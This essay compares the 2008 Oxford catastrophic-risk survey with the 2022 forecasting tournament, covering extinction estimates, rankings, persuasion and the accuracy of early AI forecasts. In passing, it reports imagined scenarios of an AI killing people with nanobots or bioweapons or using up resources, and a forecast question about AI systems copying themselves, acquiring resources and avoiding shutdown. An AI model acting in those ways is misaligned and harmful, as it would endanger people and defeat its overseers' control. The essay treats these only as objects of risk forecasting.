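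The 2008 survey's closest equivalent to the 2022 tournament's "catastrophe" is a billion deaths. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of ten per cent of the population, about 800 million people in 2022, within five years. That death toll is lower, but the time limit made the threshold harder to reach. An AI that killed two billion people at a steady rate over twenty years would have met the 2008 threshold but not the 2022 one.

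The 2022 tournament's nuclear question covered "incidents involving nuclear weapons", including terrorism and launches after a false alarm. The 2008 survey listed nuclear terrorism separately, but it added too little to the extinction figures for this difference to matter.

### The figures side by side

All figures below are medians for the period up to 2100. "Specialists" means AI experts in the AI row, nuclear experts in the nuclear weapons row and biorisk experts in the pathogen rows. The last row pools experts from every field.

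| Risk | 2008: a billion dead | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Specialists: catastrophe | 2008: extinction | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 2.13% | 12% | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 10% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 2% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 5% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.05% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
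| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | No question | No question | 5% | No question | No question |
| All causes | No question | 9% | 20% | 19% | 1% | 6% |

The 2008 figures in the nuclear row are for nuclear wars only. At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction by AI, but those are the totals for all causes.

The specialists' extinction estimates are fairly close to those of 2008. They are a little over half as high for AI and nuclear weapons, half as high for engineered pathogens and a fifth as high for natural ones. The superforecasters were much less worried than either group, with medians about 13 times lower than the 2008 figures for AI and nuclear weapons and 200 times lower for engineered pathogens.

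Both groups in the tournament also gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything, at least where there were past events to count.

### Which risk came first

The four risks that appeared in both exercises come in this order.

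| Threshold | 2008 participants | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion dead, or catastrophe | Nuclear and engineered pathogens tie, then AI and natural pathogens tie | Nuclear, AI, natural pathogens, engineered pathogens | AI, nuclear, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens |
| Extinction | AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear, natural pathogens | AI, nuclear, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens | AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear, natural pathogens |

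AI ranks first as an extinction risk in all three columns. At the lower threshold, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, so AI's rank in their forecasts depended on the level of harm, as it had in 2008. The specialists ranked AI first at both thresholds.

The specialists' order for extinction matches the 2008 order exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But each specialist median comes from a different small panel, so no single group made this ranking, and people who chose to study a danger may rate it higher than others would. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on extinction. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the biorisk experts' median for engineered pathogens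 was 1%, higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

The superforecasters' ranking is better evidence, because largely the same people answered every question. Their median for AI was about 5.1 times their median for nuclear weapons. The 2008 estimate for AI was 5 times the estimate for nuclear war, and the specialists' ratio was about 5.5. The three groups closely agreed on how AI compared with nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, though they disagreed widely about how dangerous the world was.

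The close match is partly luck, because the questions differed and medians of small groups are imprecise. Other careful estimates can also give different ratios. Ord estimated that AI was a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, so Hadshar overstates the agreement by writing that Ord and the superforecasters had the same ratios.

#### The effect of the deadline

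The 2008 form had one deadline, 2100. The XPT had three, and AI did not lead at all of them.

| Deadline | Superforecasters: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear | Specialists: AI | Specialists: nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to end humanity by 2030, while the specialists' median estimates for the two were equal. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the AI risk after 2050, as would be expected for a technology that did not yet exist in its dangerous form. The 2008 participants may well have expected the AI risk to come late too, and might have ranked AI lower if their form had asked only about the period up to 2030.

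#### Disasters that stop short of extinction

In 2008 the median for extinction by AI equalled the median for a billion deaths, a ratio of 100%. The same calculation with the 2022 medians gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. These ratios have the same weakness as the earlier ones, but the fall from 2008 is large.

The teams' written arguments help to explain the difference. Hadshar reports that sceptical forecasters stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. Others answered that an AI might not need to hunt anyone. It could use up resources that people need, or change the environment to suit itself, for example by cooling the planet. The 2008 participants had probably thought less about whether some people would survive.

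Even so, AI's ratio remained much higher than that for nuclear weapons, which was about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists. This is how the superforecasters' answers could place AI second to nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe but first as a cause of extinction.

#### Where they would spend the money

Besides asking for probabilities, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks. They asked before and after the tournament. AI received the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

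Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded. Someone who considers nuclear weapons the bigger problem could still give the next $10,000 to AI if governments were already spending heavily on nuclear security.

### What became of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had already fallen far behind AI in the LessWrong polls, and the 2022 XPT had no question about it. The only man-made causes for which participants estimated the risk of extinction were AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens.

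The organisers chose to leave nanotechnology out, so its omission is poor evidence of what the participants believed. Their estimates of the total extinction risk are more informative, because a consistent forecaster can't rate nanotechnology as more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. The superforecasters' median for all causes was 1%, so their median for nanotechnology could have been at most 1%, compared with 5% in 2008. The experts' total was 6%, so they could in principle still have put nanotechnology at 5%.

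According to Hadshar, teams in the debates imagined an AI causing a catastrophe with "nanobots", bioweapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. In 2008 a participant could have counted deaths from an AI's nanobots under nanotechnology weapons. The 2022 estimates for AI may therefore include some of the risk previously attributed to nanotechnology, although the AI estimates did not rise.

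The most likely reason for the decline is that nobody had come close to building a nanofactory by 2022, while AI systems could already write fluent prose and computer code. The community that had warned about both technologies had also shifted its attention, but it is hard to say how much the lack of progress in nanotechnology caused that shift.

The XPT had no question on nanotechnology weapons or war in general, the risks ranked closest to AI in 2008. Their absence makes AI's lead in the XPT look clearer than it was. A participant who thought a war with some future weapon was the greatest danger could reflect that only in their estimate of total extinction risk.

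### Respondents, wording and events

The 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament differed in who answered, what they were asked and when. The tournament helps isolate the effect of who answered, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in the same months. The experts' median estimates of extinction risk were about 8 times as high as the superforecasters' for AI, 7 times for nuclear weapons, 6 times for natural pathogens and 100 times for engineered ones. Changing the respondents was therefore enough to change the AI estimate by a factor of about 8, compared with a factor of 13 between the 2008 participants and the superforecasters.

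The tournament group most like the Oxford audience was probably the experts on existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives their median forecasts for nuclear weapons as about 7% for catastrophe and 0.7% for extinction. The 2008 figures for nuclear war were 10% and 1%. The tournament group had only 15 people, so this is weak evidence that similar people gave similar answers fourteen years apart.

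The institute also surveyed 478 members of the public, all college graduates, who were more worried about nuclear weapons than any of these groups were. Their median estimates were 10% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2% for extinction caused by nuclear weapons. The extinction figure was 27 times the superforecasters' median.

#### Whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust

Superforecasters earned their record of accuracy on questions about the next year or two, mostly in politics and economics. Experts know more about their subjects, but many of those in the tournament came from a community that already worried about extinction. One reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the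 idea that AI might kill everyone.

Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, tended to give lower estimates of extinction by AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that group of experts contained only five people. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters scored higher because they were good at predicting one another, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect familiarity instead of better judgement about the future.

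The experts' answers on biology were inconsistent. Their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters', yet they thought extinction by an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups had failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular events. The experts might also have been thinking of causes that the other questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, the gap is partly due to the experts counting under disease what others would have counted under AI.

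#### Effects of the questions

The period up to 2100 was 92 years long in 2008 and 78 in 2022. At a constant yearly risk, the shorter period would reduce a 5% estimate to about 4.3%, a drop far too small to explain the superforecasters' 0.38%. The correction should be even smaller for AI, since people expected most of the danger to come late in the century. The 2022 tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which would have raised its estimates slightly.

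Whether people answer in odds or percentages may matter far more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The two versions also gave respondents different examples of everyday probabilities, so the format may not be the only cause. In a comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

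Both the 2008 report and the XPT used percentages, so this effect could have inflated both sets of figures. It would affect the ranking less, because a respondent who inflates every estimate by the same factor still ranks the risks in the same order.

The later answers were also not independent of the earlier ones. The notes for the XPT's question on AI listed seven previous estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. Participants who started from 5% would have ended up closer to the 2008 figure than they would have on their own.

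#### Effects of fourteen years

Every extinction figure in the table is lower for 2022 than for 2008, although one might expect events between the two exercises to have raised estimates for all three kinds of risk. AI improved greatly, COVID-19 killed millions of people and Russia invaded Ukraine.

The teams estimated from history that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries, which implies a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. Most then lowered this figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. The median forecast for natural pathogens killing that many people was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts.

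The nuclear scenario that teams mentioned most was Russia using nuclear weapons after a defeat in Ukraine, or if President Putin saw a threat to his regime. Some thought the world was in an unusually dangerous period, and others replied that recent news was distorting their judgement. The specialists' median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', while their median for nuclear extinction was seven times as high. The institute concludes that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

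The effect of AI's progress is the hardest to isolate. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made many people take AI seriously. The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 2008 median, but it comes from different people answering a more precise question after months of discussion. Progress in AI might have raised every individual's estimate while the change of respondents lowered the median. Testing this would have required giving the 2008 form to some of the 2022 participants, or asking the Oxford participants the same questions again.

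### Why the debate changed few minds

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and that the two sides disagreed most about long-run threats from AI.

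This is surprising if people treat one another's opinions as evidence. Someone who puts a risk at 0.4% and meets an equally thoughtful person who puts it at 3% has some reason to raise their estimate, and the other person has some reason to lower theirs. After enough discussion, their estimates should be much closer.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said that written threads, in which people replied at different times, did not suit such complicated subjects and that calls would have been better. Another described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. By then, this participant had forgotten the question and had to rely on old notes. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

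Karger and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were. These findings fit the explanation, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would reasonably make the same pattern of forecasts.

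The estimates for disease changed more than those for AI, although participants never debated extinction by disease. Between the first and last surveys, both groups' medians for extinction by natural pathogens fell about tenfold. The superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens also fell tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Participants may have learned something from related questions, or found it easy to change numbers they had never had to defend. Half the biorisk experts did not answer the last survey, so their dropping out may explain some of the change in the experts' medians. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as "the gold standard" for biological catastrophes, but its estimates of extinction from disease were among those that changed most between surveys.

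#### Timing or danger

The gap on AI was mostly about how dangerous the technology would be, rather than how soon it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that could replace human labour completely or change the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%. Without it, the same people had given 0.225% and 2%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

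These answers are hard to reconcile with the groups' predictions about progress. Karger says that the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system in 2060 and the AI experts expected one in 2046. If each group gave at least a 50% chance of general AI by 2070, its overall estimate of extinction should have been at least half its conditional one:

- superforecasters: 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, compared with the 0.225% they gave
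- AI experts: 0.5 × 6% = 3%, compared with the 2% they gave

The tournament defined an advanced AI system by a list of capabilities, which may be an easier standard to meet than replacing human labour. Medians can also produce a mismatch like this even when each participant's forecasts are consistent. But some participants may not have connected their forecasts of when AI would arrive with their estimates of its risk, even after months of work.

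#### A smaller group with more time

The institute then brought together 22 people with opposite views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Their estimates hardly changed, even though they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments well.

The organisers looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even if that happened, they would raise their estimate only to 1%.

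The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population with a large fall in well-being, so the figures are not comparable with 0.1% and 25%. The longer-term estimates do suggest that many sceptics expected the danger to come later, so a survey that asked only about risks before 2100 would make them appear unworried.

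Karger found the most support for the explanations that the groups had different long-run expectations and that they had different views of the world beyond AI. The tournament results also support the second explanation, because participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Someone who thinks that societies are fragile and governments respond badly has reason to give higher estimates for all three without changing their order. This may be why groups with such different views could agree that AI was the most likely of the listed causes of human extinction.

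The forecasters can next be compared when the questions for 2030 resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term extinction risk, according to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Karger expects short-range questions to reveal little about this, because the participants most and least worried about AI answered them very similarly.

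## Which early forecasts events have tested

Nobody can confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. If people are alive in 2100 to score the 2008 survey, a participant who gave extinction a 0.01% chance will seem more accurate than one who gave it 19%, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky. But the early surveys also included questions about smaller disasters and nearer dates, and the outcomes of a few are now known.

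### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so one result can't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated unless they claimed to be certain. If it rains after a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the forecast may still have been good.

Even twenty results leave a lot of doubt about whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a calibrated person gives twenty unrelated events a 60% chance each, about twelve should happen, but eight or sixteen wouldn't be very surprising. Someone who says 60% when the real chance is 75% would see about fifteen happen, which is within that range.

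Another problem with the 2008 questions is that they can only be answered "yes" before 2100. The question about wars, for example, is answered "yes" once they have killed a million people, but it can't be answered "no" until 2100. A participant who put the chance of a million deaths at 100% for every risk would therefore have a perfect record so far.

### War and pandemics since 2008

The 2008 participants' median estimate was a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people before 2100. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, counts deaths in organised violence from news reports and other sources.

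| Year | Deaths in organised violence |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 120,000 |
| 2022 | 310,000 |
| 2023 | 154,000 |
| 2024 | 187,000 |
| 2025 | 244,600 |

The five figures total about 1.02 million. The 2021 figure comes from *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023), and the next two come from *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 figure comes from *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (OPB, 2026), and the last comes from *UCDP* (Uppsala University, 2026).

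Wars had probably passed the threshold by the end of 2023. In *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements*, Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg reported almost 76,000 deaths in 2018, after four years of decline from a 2014 peak that works out at about 133,000. Their figures imply at least about 494,000 deaths from 2014 to 2018. Adding the table's figures for 2021 to 2023 brings the total to about 1.08 million, without counting 2008 to 2013, 2019 or 2020.

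UCDP's totals include massacres of civilians and fighting between drug cartels, which some participants might not have called war. Leaving those out would reduce the 2025 total to about 153,600. But the data exclude deaths from disease and starvation caused by conflict (Our World in Data, *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War*, 2024). UCDP can also revise its counts considerably, as it did with the 2022 total, which it first put at 237,000. Even on a strict definition of war, another seventy years of fighting would probably push deaths past the threshold.

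The participants deserve little credit for this forecast, because it was easy. Reaching a million deaths by 2100 takes about 11,000 a year, and even 2018, a relatively quiet year, had nearly seven times that many.

Participants gave a median chance of 60% that the biggest natural pandemic would kill at least a million people. COVID-19 has killed far more than a million. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* gives 7.0 million reported deaths from the disease between 2020 and 2023, and estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from past trends.

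Whether COVID-19 was a natural pandemic is still in dispute. According to WHO (2025), an advisory group of 27 experts concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to humans from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of work at laboratories in Wuhan. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the debate intensified again in July 2026 after the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a former US government health official.

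COVID-19 clearly makes the answer to one of the two pandemic questions "yes", most likely the one about natural pandemics. If scientists had altered the virus and it then escaped, it would count as an engineered pandemic, for which the median estimate was 30%.

HIV was already killing more than a million people a year in 2008, so a participant who counted it should have answered close to 100%. The median answer of 60% suggests that most participants were thinking of a new outbreak, which also fits Sandberg and Bostrom's description of the survey as being about disasters that "will" happen.

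For a new outbreak, 60% was arguably too low. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people, and the one in 1918 killed far more. If pandemics of this size arrive at random three times a century, the chance of at least one in 92 years is:

1 − e^(−3 × 0.92) ≈ 94%

The same calculation gives 60%, the survey's median, if it counts only the 1918 pandemic. The match is probably a coincidence, but participants may well have remembered 1918 and forgotten the other pandemics. They may also have expected better vaccines and surveillance to prevent a repeat.

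### Watson

At the Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the human champions of Jeopardy, an American television quiz that relies on puns and general knowledge. The median estimate was 64.5%. Watson won the match, which was played on 14–16 February.

Individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%. The philosophers were the most sceptical group, with a median of 50%. Academics from other fields and people in business had a median of 70%, but the difference was not significant. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that one respondent had mistaken a training match for the real one and thought Watson had already won.

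The median forecast had a Brier score of about 0.13, better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. The most confident respondent scored 0.01, and the most doubtful scored 0.49.

This doesn't mean that the most confident respondent knew most about AI. Suppose someone had no idea whether the philosophers' 50% or the other group's 70% was the true probability. After Watson's win, they should think it only 58% likely that 70% was right:

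0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58%

And whichever group understood quiz machines better would not necessarily be better at judging whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Dates for human-level AI

Respondents to the early polls estimated when AI would reach several milestones, some much harder than others. The table shows the median years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each.

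| Poll | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Pass the third grade at school | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Do Nobel-quality work | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews | Be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

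According to AI Impacts, only 20 of Kruel's interviewees gave all three dates. His wording allowed for a machine that was better than humans "perhaps unevenly", so his milestone is the easier of the last two to reach. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and they have since gone far beyond that standard.

AI is also speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. There is a good case that AI had reached Kruel's milestone by late 2026, about nine years before the median date. The median interviewee had allowed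 a 10% chance of it by 2025, so an early arrival wouldn't prove that the forecast was badly calibrated.

The 2011 milestone is harder to judge because it included common sense and social skills as well as scientific creativity. The median respondent gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching it before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the results of its April and May survey. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

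The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the superforecasters also gave 80%. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

The 2011 poll also gave 2050, but for a different milestone. Its respondents had in mind a machine that could replace people, while the 2026 panel needed one that could beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job, and had to imagine most of its own members agreeing that this had happened. This difference makes it hard to tell whether experts' expectations stayed the same over those fifteen years, as the matching dates suggest, or became slightly more cautious, as the 2026 panel's 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) suggests if taken literally.

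The panel's short-range forecasts were already starting to look too low before the survey closed. On 20 April, the best AI model could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

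Other forecasters expect much faster progress than the panel does. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. Such a system might still fail the panel's test, which covers every non-physical occupation, so both forecasts could be right.

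### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a much larger test, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It scored tournament participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

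Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This supports the early surveys' use of medians, though only for questions where people's errors differ enough to cancel out.

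On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the average probability that each gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
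| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by only about 2.5 to 1.

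The experts' advantage may partly reflect a general optimism about technology, which made them less accurate on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

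Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a series of contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021 to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, but it is less clear who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that experts in the same contests underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

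Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but had also underestimated it, as had Todd himself, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

Some of the errors have been small. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, partly because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend.

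### Does faster progress mean a higher risk of extinction?

People who were worried about AI in 2008 could argue that events have proved them right. The superforecasters thought extinction by AI was much less likely than the experts did, and they were more surprised by AI's progress. If they misjudged how fast AI would improve, their estimates of its danger deserve less trust.

An AI that can win a mathematics medal isn't necessarily any likelier to kill everyone. In the earlier formula, faster progress raises the chance that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2100, but not necessarily the chance that it would then end humanity. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was only 1% even when the tournament's organisers told them to assume general AI by 2070. That was a sixth of the AI experts' median, so a mistake about timing alone would explain little of the gap.

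This reply is mostly right, but it separates speed from danger too sharply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that underestimating progress adds to the risk, because companies and governments plan for weaker systems than they get. A superforecaster who gave 1% because they expected decades of gradual improvement in which to fix problems would have reason to raise that figure if progress came suddenly.

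The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants were more worried. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. However, the accuracy scores covered subjects such as hydrogen prices, which may have little to do with understanding AI. A comparison using only the AI questions would be more relevant, although four closely related results would be too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

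AI systems may soon provide their own forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and the chance of extinction given superintelligence is one such forecast. The AI systems' track record, like that of the superforecasters, comes from questions whose outcomes became known.

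Even if recent surprises justify higher estimates, they don't especially vindicate the 2008 ranking. The superforecasters who underestimated AI also ranked it first as a cause of extinction, so raising their estimate would only increase its lead. The Oxford participants gave nanotechnology weapons the same 5% as AI, without predicting when either would arrive. Those weapons have made little progress, which weakens the case that the participants had foresight about AI.

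One of the next tournament questions to resolve is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will be another large surprise about AI's abilities, but people will still disagree about whether those abilities are likely to end humanity.
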